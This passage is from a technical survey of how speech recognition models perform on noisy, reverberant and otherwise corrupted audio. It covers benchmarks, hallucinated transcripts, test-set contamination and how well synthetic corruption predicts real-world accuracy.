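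For systems that answer questions about spoken passages, language can affect accuracy much more than a moderate corruption does. In PolySpeech-100, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, changing the speed by 20% lowered four models' accuracy by only 2 to 3 points on average. Without corruption, Fun-Audio-Chat answered 84.8% of questions correctly in ten major languages and 43.3% in 81 less common ones, where guessing would give 25%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a smaller gap, from 94.3% to 84.6%. These scores measure comprehension as well as recognition, so they can't be compared with WERs.

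### The older ranking from Speech Robust Bench

SRB still covers more corruptions than any other sweep, but its recognisers date from 2024 or earlier, so its ranking is now mainly of historical interest. Shah and colleagues found that Whisper large-v2 was the most robust model in English on average, although it was then only tenth on the Open ASR Leaderboard, which is based mostly on clean speech. Canary 1B, then first on that leaderboard, came fifth for robustness.

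SRB's average covers nine categories. Four of them are not corruptions of a clean recording: accents, synthetic voices, near-microphone recordings of meetings and dinner parties, and distant-microphone recordings of them. The last column of the table averages only the other five, which are environmental noise, white noise, spatial acoustics, special effects and audio processing.

| Recogniser | Clean WER (%) | NWERD, nine categories | NWERD, five corruption categories |
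|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0 | 13.0 | 5.2 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9 | 15.0 | 6.5 |
| Whisper medium | 7.9 | 15.4 | 8.5 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 6.0 | 15.9 | 8.2 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0 | 17.5 | 11.1 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4 | 33.5 | 21.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 7.7 | 33.5 | 21.6 |
| Whisper base | 9.6 | 33.6 | 29.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7 | 42.4 | 29.2 |

Scoring the recognisers on the corruptions alone hardly changes their order, but it widens the gaps between the leading systems. Canary's score is then more than twice Whisper large-v2's. Meetings and dinner parties are hard for every recogniser and account for nearly two thirds of Whisper large-v2's overall average, so including them makes the leading systems look more alike.

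### Size

Larger models were more robust than smaller ones in the Whisper, Parakeet and wav2vec 2.0 families, but not in the HuBERT family. Comparisons within a family are the most informative because models in the same family share a design and much of their training data.

FFASR supports the same conclusion with newer models. Compressed versions of Whisper and the smallest Canary models matched the other systems on close-microphone speech but fell furthest behind at low SNR. The two smallest original Whisper models did worst, with WERs of 117% for base and 137% for tiny. Saini and colleagues caution that better-trained small models might behave differently.

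*Oído* (2026) describes small speech recognition models that run on a five-dollar microcontroller. Across 14 conditions with noise or reverberation, they made 31% to 45% fewer errors than the compact recognisers Whisper tiny and Moonshine tiny. Car noise at 5 dB raised their error rate by less than 0.3 points. Babble from four talkers, strong reverberation and distant microphones were the hardest conditions.

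A larger model can also do worse by inserting extra words. On Indian-accented English without added corruption, Ginjala and colleagues measured a WER of 17.6% for Whisper small, 13.2% for medium and 19.0% for large-v3. The largest model substituted the fewest words, but insertions made up half of its errors.

### Training data

Shah and colleagues found that the number of hours of training data had only a minor influence on robustness. But those hours aren't directly comparable across models. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learned mostly from 60,000 hours of speech without transcripts, while Whisper learned from 680,000 hours with transcripts and probably from much more varied recordings.

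Two comparisons within SRB suggest that the content of the training data matters a good deal. The self-trained version of wav2vec 2.0 large uses the same network as the ordinary version, but its developers also trained it on transcripts that a recogniser had produced for unlabelled speech. Its average NWERD is 33.5, against 42.4 for the ordinary version. HuBERT XL and Parakeet CTC both have about a billion parameters and use CTC, yet HuBERT's score is twice as high. Their encoder designs also differ, so this gap can't be attributed to data alone.

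Fine-tuning on a narrow set of recordings can make a model worse at transcribing corrupted audio. Gündüz fine-tuned Whisper large-v3-turbo on 997 hours of Turkish, over half of it from one collection of podcasts. The new model came first on a public test of broadcast speech, with a WER of 9.0%, against 11.9% for the best unmodified model. But on the test with noise and Opus compression, it averaged 13.5%, against 10.9% for the original turbo model. Gündüz calls this "acoustic narrowing", meaning that the model handles a smaller range of recordings well.

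In the published figures, the fine-tuned model's WER was already 2.6 points higher than the original's on the clean sentences, and corruption didn't widen the gap. From clean speech to the average of all 20 versions, the fine-tuned model's WER rose by 4.3 points and the original's by 4.4. Fine-tuning therefore made the model worse at this kind of read speech but no more sensitive to noise or compression. A later version of the model, which Gündüz trained with added noise and reverberation, had a lower WER overall but a larger rise, of 5.2 points.

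The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the model. In a second experiment, Gündüz fine-tuned an encoder-decoder model and a CTC model on the same recordings, changing a similar share of the parameters in each. On speech unlike the training recordings, the encoder-decoder model's error rate rose by 2.2 points, while the CTC model's fell by 3.5.

Training on corrupted speech also complicates comparisons. According to *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026), IBM trained the model on speech at 0.8× to 1.2× speed and on copies with noise at −5 to 20 dB, reverberation, filtering and codec damage. Sweeps use nearly the same corruptions, so any lead it has over models trained without them may partly reflect this training.

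### Architecture

In SRB, transducers did better on average than encoder-decoder and CTC models under ordinary corruptions. The fairest comparison is between the two Parakeet models, which have the same developer and number of parameters. The transducer's average is 15.0 and the CTC version's is 15.9, a much smaller difference than the gap between either model and HuBERT. However, the CTC version did slightly better on meetings and dinner parties.

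Another explanation for differences among recent systems, proposed by Ginjala and colleagues, is how heavily a model compresses the audio before its decoder receives it. They cite the WERs after 30% of the audio had been silenced, but subtracting the clean WERs largely removes the pattern.

| Recogniser | Audio compression before a language-model decoder | Clean (%) | 30% silenced (%) | Rise (points) |
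|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Low | 4.7 | 33.9 | 29.2 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | Medium | 6.6 | 35.8 | 29.2 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | High | 8.0 | 38.4 | 30.4 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | High | 9.0 | 43.4 | 34.4 |
| Whisper large-v3 | – | 7.8 | 36.8 | 29.0 |
| Whisper small | – | 11.5 | 57.8 | 46.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | – | 32.2 | 58.9 | 26.7 |

The rise is almost identical for Qwen3-ASR, Canary-Qwen and Whisper large-v3, despite their different designs. Wav2vec 2.0 has the smallest rise, most likely because it would have got many of the silenced words wrong anyway. Compression may still explain part of the difference for Granite-Speech-2B. Compression is more clearly linked to repeated text, since 30% of Canary-Qwen's inserted words were repetitions, a share between those of Qwen3-ASR and the Granite models.

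### Differences between groups of speakers

Corruption can widen or narrow the differences in WER between groups of speakers. On clean recordings from the United States, all nine recognisers that Ginjala and colleagues tested had a higher WER for Black speakers than for any other group. Severe corruption usually narrowed the relative gaps by making every group's WER high. Silencing 30% of the audio had this effect.

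Adding silence had the opposite effect on some Whisper models, although it leaves all the words intact. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence equal to 25% of each recording's length, Whisper small's WER on African-accented English rose about fourfold, while its WER on Canadian English barely changed. The ratio of the highest accent WER to the lowest rose from 3.2 to 15.0. With 50% or 75% silence, it fell almost back to 3.2. Some accent groups may have had as few as 50 recordings, so a few transcripts with many extra words could have produced the peak.

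With Whisper large-v3, the longest silences changed which accents had the most errors. WER on speech from England rose from 7.7% to 30.4%, while WER on Indian-accented speech fell from 19.2% to 14.5%. The fall apparently occurred because the silence interrupted the insertions that had inflated the WER.

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the smallest differences between accents on clean speech, with a WER ratio of 1.8. Noise at 10 dB raised the ratio to 3.0. WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian speakers and fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian speakers. Noise is unlikely to have made Canadian speech easier to recognise, so part of the change in the ratio is probably chance. Reporting each group's WER beside the ratio lets readers spot such cases.

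In SRB, neither men's nor women's speech consistently led to more errors. On average, recognisers made more errors on women's speech in the English and Spanish audiobooks, and on men's speech in TED talks, Common Voice and meetings. These collections have different speakers, so the differences may reflect who took part more than any general effect of a speaker's sex.

### Text that nobody spoke

The most worrying failures look like good transcripts. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) describes hallucination in speech recognition as fluent text with no phonetic connection to what the person said. Writing "five" for "nine" is an ordinary error, since the words sound alike. The boundary between ordinary errors and hallucinations isn't always sharp. In an example from Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper large-v3 turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens", which keeps some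 of the sound but replaces the meaning.

Researchers estimate how often this happens in several ways:

- **Inserted words.** These are easy to count but include harmless additions such as an extra "the".
- **Repetition.** A program can look for repeated phrases without needing a reference transcript, but it misses invented text that doesn't repeat.
- **Change of meaning.** A language model can compare the transcript with the reference, at the risk of making its own mistakes.
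- **Human annotation.** This is the most direct method and the slowest.

In *HALAS* (2026), human annotators marked 21.4% to 43.8% of difficult real recordings as containing hallucinations, depending on the recogniser. Only about 1.1% contained loops. Word error rates on these recordings ranged from 31% to 110%, so the hallucination and loop rates don't apply to ordinary speech.

The low figure for loops in *HALAS* is compatible with the sweep by Ginjala and colleagues, in which loops supplied 86% of Whisper small's inserted words after silencing, because *HALAS* counts recordings and the sweep counts words. For example, if one recording in a hundred contains a loop of 300 words and the other 99 contain half an extra word each on average, loops make up 86% of the inserted words. A developer needs both counts because loops are easy to detect automatically, unlike a single plausible sentence.

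For the same reason, a very high error rate doesn't necessarily mean frequent hallucination. On very short Japanese utterances, Whisper large-v3 had a character error rate of 154%, but Tay and colleagues estimated its hallucination rate at only 9.4%. A few very long outputs could explain both numbers. On English speech cut off mid-sentence, estimated hallucination rates ranged from 6.1% for Qwen2-Audio to 12.4% for GPT-4o Transcribe.

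Corruption often makes recognisers leave words out instead. The results on meetings in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* separate the types of error:

| Recogniser | Clean WER (%) | Noisy WER (%) | Change in deletions (points) | Change in insertions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 30.4 | 35.8 | +5.2 | −1.5 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 31.9 | 39.7 | +6.0 | −0.1 |
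| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 32.7 | 42.3 | +7.5 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 33.1 | 43.4 | +8.7 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 39.3 | 47.0 | +5.5 | +0.1 |

Deletions accounted for 72% to 95% of each rise, and insertions fell slightly for four of the five. Zoom's extra errors on whispered speech were also almost all missing words. By contrast, Saini and colleagues found mainly repeated phrases and invented sentences when they inspected the small Whisper models' output at low SNR. Whether a recogniser omits words or outputs words that were never spoken therefore depends at least as much on the model as on the corruption.

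Omitting a word can be as harmful as inventing one, for instance if the missing word is "not". But after an omission, the remaining text still comes from the recording, and a gap in the timing may alert a reader that something is missing.

### People and machines

Listeners still understand some corrupted speech that recognisers fail on. Human annotators had an error rate of 4.7% on samples from WildASR, while the seven recognisers averaged 5.7% even on clean read sentences. Tay and colleagues don't break the human figure down by corruption or language, so people may also have struggled with the harshest levels.

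In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), paid online listeners also generally beat every configuration of Google's recogniser and Whisper on recordings of New Jersey licence plates that had passed through radio and telephone codecs. The tests of the recognisers used fairly little data. Licence plates are also hard for a recogniser with a strong language prior, because the letters already heard give almost no clue to the next one.

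Machines can match or beat listeners on ordinary sentences, as Kim and colleagues found with Whisper on second-language speech in noise. Sentences provide much more context for predicting words, and Whisper was trained on far more voices than any listener has heard. These two results suggest that the comparison depends on how predictable the words are, though the studies also differ in their listeners and corruptions.

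Adolfi and colleagues applied manipulations from decades of hearing research to speech over a wide range of settings. They compared patterns of failure rather than averages, checking whether older neural recognisers, including wav2vec 2.0, failed at the same settings as people.

| Manipulation | People | Recognisers |
|---|---|---|
| Cut speech into short pieces and play each backwards | Understand nearly everything with pieces of 5 to 50 milliseconds | Closely similar |
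| Shuffle the audio samples within short pieces | Understand less as the pieces grow | Similar, and fail completely at about 2 milliseconds |
| Compress or stretch speech | Cope up to a factor of 3 or 4, less well with compression | Similar |
| Replace part of the speech with silence or noise | Cope well when the gaps last about 10 to 100 milliseconds | Differ from each other, with wav2vec 2.0 closest to people |
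| Add silences to compressed speech | Understand much more | Only get worse |

Recognisers and people could agree on the first three rows without processing speech the same way. If reversing a 100-millisecond piece destroys the cues that identify a consonant, any system that relies on those cues will fail at about the same point. The last row is stronger evidence of a difference, since people recover and none of the recognisers did.

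People can also report that they didn't understand something, while a recogniser normally returns text without any such warning. In the listening test for *Too Good to Be True*, participants marked incomprehensible speech with a special tag. *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (2026) studies whether models can recognise when audio is too degraded to transcribe. It judges each recording by the model's own errors on it, because the same SNR can lead to very different errors depending on the sentence, noise and model.

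## How well synthetic corruptions predict real performance

A company choosing a speech recogniser for its call centre wants to know how many words the recogniser will get wrong on real calls. Testing it on synthetic corruptions at graded severity helps the company only if the results also hold for those calls.

Shah and colleagues defend synthetic corruption on the grounds that real recordings mix problems that are hard to separate. Common Voice includes cheap microphones, background noise and non-native pronunciation, often in the same clip. A recogniser's error rate on it may reflect average performance in use, but a developer can't tell from that rate which problem to fix. With synthetic corruption, the tester knows the cause, has a clean version of every corrupted recording, and can choose any severity.

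The main objections to synthetic tests are that software mixing ignores how people, rooms and devices behave in noise, and that most tests apply one corruption at a time. Developers also train on many of the same corruptions, and the clean recordings often come from public test sets that they have had years to optimise for. Some of these objections have much stronger evidence than others.

### Simulated and recorded versions of the same test

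The best comparisons come from the CHiME challenges, public contests held since 2011 in recognising speech in everyday noise. For the third challenge, people read newspaper sentences into a tablet with six microphones on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and beside streets. The organisers also mixed clean speech with background noise to imitate those recordings. The test set has 1,320 recordings of each kind.

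Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*, found that most methods of cleaning up and recognising speech performed consistently on real and simulated recordings. The exception was a type of beamforming, which combines several microphones to favour sound from the speaker's direction. Earlier researchers had found that related methods did misleadingly well on simulated data, probably because simulated speakers stay exactly where the program's calculations place them.

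Synthetic and real test data can give similar average results but rank systems differently. *Scenario Aware Speech Recognition* (2021) reports single-microphone results on the next CHiME challenge. It tests the effect of giving the recogniser a learned representation meant to capture the acoustic scenario.

| Recogniser | Development, real (%) | Development, simulated (%) | Test, real (%) | Test, simulated (%) |
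|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.28 | 6.52 | 11.68 | 11.98 |
| With the added representation | 4.43 | 6.55 | 10.29 | 12.03 |

The baseline's word error rates on the real and simulated test recordings differ by only 0.3 percentage points. But the change removed 12% of the errors on the real recordings and none on the simulated ones, and the development set shows the same pattern. A developer testing only on simulated recordings would have discarded a useful improvement.

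The REVERB challenge of 2014 is less informative, although it too had real and simulated data. Speakers in the simulated data were 0.5 or 2 metres from the microphones, while those in the real recordings were about 1 or 2.5 metres away, in a different room. Vincent and colleagues point out that the different distances rule out a fair comparison, so the gap between the baseline recogniser's WER of 49.2% on the real recordings and its simulated results can't be used to measure the effect of simulation.

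Simulated data predicted real performance less well in a contest on speech enhancement for hearing aids. According to *Overview Of The 2023 Icassp Sp Clarity Challenge* (2023), five teams beat the baseline on simulated data, but four did so on recordings from a real room, and by a much smaller margin. The organisers blame a mismatch between the simulated and real data that harmed machine-learning methods. Possible causes they list include differences between real and simulated room responses, and people speaking differently to a distant microphone.

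Simulation therefore seems good enough to estimate roughly how many errors a recogniser will make on one microphone in ordinary noise. It is less reliable for choosing between systems whose error rates differ by a point or two, or for judging methods that depend on the exact positions of speakers and microphones. The recognisers in these comparisons are also several years old.

### What mixing leaves out

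People in noisy places speak louder and at a higher pitch, lengthen their vowels and put more of their vocal energy into high frequencies. The first formant usually rises too, because the mouth opens wider. Researchers call this the Lombard effect, after Étienne Lombard, a French doctor who described it in 1911.

Mixing calm studio speech with café noise at 5 dB SNR reproduces the relative loudness of speech and noise, but not the way people change their voices when they talk in noise (Lombard speech). This could make the test too hard or too easy. Listeners generally understand Lombard speech better than calm speech at the same SNR, but a recogniser trained mostly on calm speech may do worse on it. In the CHiME data, talkers in the real recordings spoke amid the noise, while the speech in the simulated recordings came from a quiet booth, yet the baseline's WERs were nearly equal. The effect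 of Lombard speech was therefore either small in those places or offset by other differences between the recordings.

The Lombard effect also changes which severity levels are realistic. If noise gets 10 dB louder and a talker responds by speaking 4 dB louder, the SNR falls by only 6 dB. Very low SNRs are therefore rarer in conversation than they would be if talkers did not raise their voices.

Speech and noise in a real room also share the room's acoustics. When a tester adds a café recording to an audiobook, the noise contains the café's reflections and the voice doesn't. This difference might help a recogniser separate them. The REVERB challenge avoided this problem by using background noise and room responses recorded in the same rooms with the same microphones.

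Recording devices alter speech and background noise together, and adding noise to a finished recording doesn't reproduce this. Vincent and colleagues found that the six microphones on one tablet differed by up to 5 dB at some frequencies. A recogniser can largely correct for a fixed difference like that. But phones and laptops also adjust the volume automatically, suppress noise and cancel echoes, and these processes respond to the sound from moment to moment. A noise suppressor, for example, may remove a weak [f] along with the hiss around it.

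### Several corruptions at once

Real recordings usually have more than one kind of damage, and the effects can compound. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, corrupted recordings of financial conference calls and transcribed them with a version of Parakeet. The noise ranged from −5 to 20 dB SNR.

| Condition | WER (%) | Rise from clean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 13.61 | – |
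| Reverberation | 13.77 | 0.16 |
| Noise | 17.57 | 3.96 |
| Noise and reverberation | 21.34 | 7.73 |
| Several distortions, no reverberation | 21.21 | 7.60 |
| Several distortions and reverberation | 26.25 | 12.64 |

Reverberation alone barely raised WER, but it added 3.8 points on top of noise and 5.0 on top of several other distortions. Noise and reverberation together raised WER by about twice the 4.1 points expected from adding their separate effects.

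The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because Peng and colleagues drew a separate random sixth of the recordings for each corrupted condition. Recordings with heavily compressed segments had a lower WER (12.23%) than the clean set, so differences of about a point may come from the sampling. The 3.6-point increase for noise and reverberation is well above that, and it agrees with Gündüz's result for noise and Opus compression.

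Part of the reason may be how testers define SNR. Suppose half the power of reverberant speech lies in the late tail, which doesn't help recognition. If testers add noise 10 dB below the total speech power, the useful half is only 7 dB above the noise. The tail also hides weak consonants, and noise covers some of the remaining cues.

Peng and colleagues didn't test whether the order of the corruptions matters, but the mathematics shows where it should. For speech $x$, noise $n$ and room response $h$, adding the noise before the reverberation gives

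$$(x + n) * h = x * h + n * h$$

Adding noise before reverberation gives $(x + n) * h$, while adding it afterwards gives $x * h + n$, where $x$ is the speech, $n$ the noise and $h$ the room's impulse response. The speech is the same in both and only the noise changes, so the order probably has a modest effect for steady noise. With clipping, the order can also change the speech, because loud noise can push speech over the clipping threshold only if the tester adds the noise first. Noise added after a telephone codec also fills the band above 4,000 Hz, which would be empty on a real call.

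### Corruptions the recogniser already knows

Developers routinely add MUSAN noise, public room responses and small speed changes to their training data. Ko, Peddinti and colleagues, in *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition*, studied simulated reverberation as a cheaper alternative to recording more speech. SRB takes its room responses from the same work, so a recogniser's training data may already include the test rooms.

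Robustness learned from one corruption may not transfer to others. In *NOPE-HYPE* (2026), researchers trained Whisper and another speech model, SeamlessM4T, on 50 hours of speech with different kinds of added noise, then tested them in real environmental noise. Training with white noise transferred poorly, especially for Whisper. Pink noise, which is stronger at low frequencies, worked better, but not as well as noise recorded in 12 environments. Noise from a detailed simulator worked about as well as the recordings.

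Transfer between real environments looks much better. Vincent and colleagues found that training and testing in different noise environments barely affected recognition, especially if the training data covered several environments. They also fitted a statistical model to each noise recording and tested how well it described the others. Models of café noise described street noise very well, but the reverse fit was poor. Training on varied noise seems to prepare a system for simpler noise better than training on simple noise prepares it for varied noise.

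These results make a good score on recorded noise more credible than a good score on white noise, even if the developer trained on both. But a system trained on some recorded noises can still do worse on others. In the Aurora-2 results from 2001, all the noises were real recordings, and WER at 5 dB was still 9 points higher on the noises absent from training.

### Test recordings the recogniser already knows

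Adding noise to a public test set leaves its transcripts unchanged, including their mistakes. SRB uses LibriSpeech, and the read sentences in WildASR come from FLEURS, another widely used set. A recogniser that has adapted to the peculiarities of such a set may also score better on the corrupted copy because of that adaptation.

In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (August 2026), researchers at Hume AI tested 11 open recognisers, mainly on VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches. They looked for cases where a recogniser couldn't have derived the published transcript from the audio alone.

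One probe used errors in the published transcripts. The researchers had four recognisers transcribe the recordings and marked a transcript as wrong where all four disagreed with it in the same way. They excluded any recogniser under test from this comparison. This produced 1,113 suspected errors, and human annotations confirmed 93% of the subset checked. The six recognisers with the lowest WERs on VoxPopuli reproduced 18% to 30% of the errors, while the other five reproduced at most 10%. A common error was leaving out "Thank you, Mr President" at the start of a speech. Cohere-Transcribe always left it out too, but included it 94% of the time when the researchers cut the recording down to the opening words.

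In another test, they silenced spoken numbers and checked whether the recogniser still wrote them. The highest rates, around 40%, were on LibriSpeech. Lucky guesses from the surrounding words don't seem to explain this, since Cohere-Transcribe recovered 27% of all silenced numbers on VoxPopuli but 36% of those hardest to guess.

The last probe tested different spellings that sound identical. VoxPopuli transcripts use "Mr" and LibriSpeech transcripts use "Mister", while LibriSpeech uses both "anyone" and "any one". Eight of the 11 recognisers matched the transcript's choice between forms like "anyone" and "any one" more often than expected by chance.

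Whether the recognisers reproduce transcript errors depends on how the recording sounds. The behaviour persisted when a synthetic copy of a test speaker's voice read the sentences, but weakened in many recognisers when a generic voice read them. The researchers also collected parliamentary speeches from June 2026, too recent for any of the recognisers to have trained on. Five of the six leading recognisers reproduced only 12% to 17% of the transcript errors in these speeches, close to the 7% to 14% for the other five recognisers. The sixth, Phi-4, stayed at 19%. It is still unclear how the behaviour arises in training. Forty per cent of VoxPopuli's test speakers also appear in one public version of its training set, but the leading recognisers reproduced no more errors for those speakers than for others.

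Noise at 10 dB sharply reduced how often three recognisers reproduced transcript errors. The share reproduced fell from 22% to 3% for Canary-Qwen, from 20% to 7% for Higgs Audio and from 17% to 4% for Parakeet. Cohere-Transcribe, Granite-Speech and Phi-4 kept reproducing the errors in both noise and reverberation. Cohere-Transcribe's rate was 29% without corruption, 29% in noise and 26% in reverberation.

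This can distort WERD. The suspected errors affect about 3% of the words in VoxPopuli. When Canary-Qwen stops reproducing 19% of them, its WER rises by about 0.6 points, even though its transcripts have become more accurate. Strong reverberation raised Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's WER by less than that in the study by Ginjala and colleagues. For Cohere, reproducing the errors lowers WER by about the same amount on clean and noisy speech, so subtracting one WER from the other cancels the effect, but both WERs remain too low. The distortion should be smaller on test sets with more accurate transcripts.

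### Real and synthetic voices

Some testers use synthesised speech instead of public recordings, which can make a test far too easy. Tay and colleagues generated child speech from the transcripts of real children's recordings. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 3.7% on the synthetic English speech and 21.7% on the real recordings. They found that the synthesiser reproduced the children's pitch but not their hesitations or unsteady articulation. The real recordings may also have had worse sound quality, which could explain part of the gap.

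For adults, the choice between human and synthetic speech can matter much less. Li and colleagues gave five spoken-dialogue systems human and synthetic versions of the same casual remarks, and the scores for the systems' replies differed by only 0.8 to 2.1 points. The top three systems kept their order, while the other two, which had been almost tied, swapped places. The scores measure conversation quality, so a transcription test might show a larger difference.

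### What a tester can do

A small set of real recordings from the intended setting is the most useful addition to a synthetic sweep. The tester can run the same recognisers on both and check whether the recognisers rank in the same order. A second microphone close to the speaker's mouth makes the recordings easier to transcribe, but in the CHiME recordings it also picked up background noise, breathing and pops, so its signal isn't a clean reference.

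To include the Lombard effect, a tester can play noise to people through closed headphones while recording them in a quiet room. This captures their raised voices without the noise, which the tester can add later at the level each person heard. The tester should apply the corruptions in the order they affect real sound, starting with the room, then noise, the microphone, the device's own processing and finally the codec.

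Testing two corruptions together requires four runs on the same sentences. The interaction is

$$I = \text{WER}_{\text{both}} - \text{WER}_{\text{noise}} - \text{WER}_{\text{reverb}} + \text{WER}_{\text{clean}}$$

A positive value means that the corruptions compound. For Peng and colleagues' figures, $I$ is 3.6 points.

Testing with newly recorded noises and room responses helps to show whether a recogniser has overfitted to an existing collection. If it does much better with MUSAN noise than with new noise of the same kind and SNR, it has probably learned something specific to MUSAN.

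Source speech recorded after the recognisers' release and kept private is the best protection against contamination. A tester who has to use a public set should at least correct its transcripts. Adding unrelated speech to the end of each recording is also a useful check, since it shouldn't affect the transcript of what came before. When the Hume researchers added eight seconds of conversation to VoxPopuli recordings, the share of transcript errors that Cohere-Transcribe reproduced fell from 30% to 6%.
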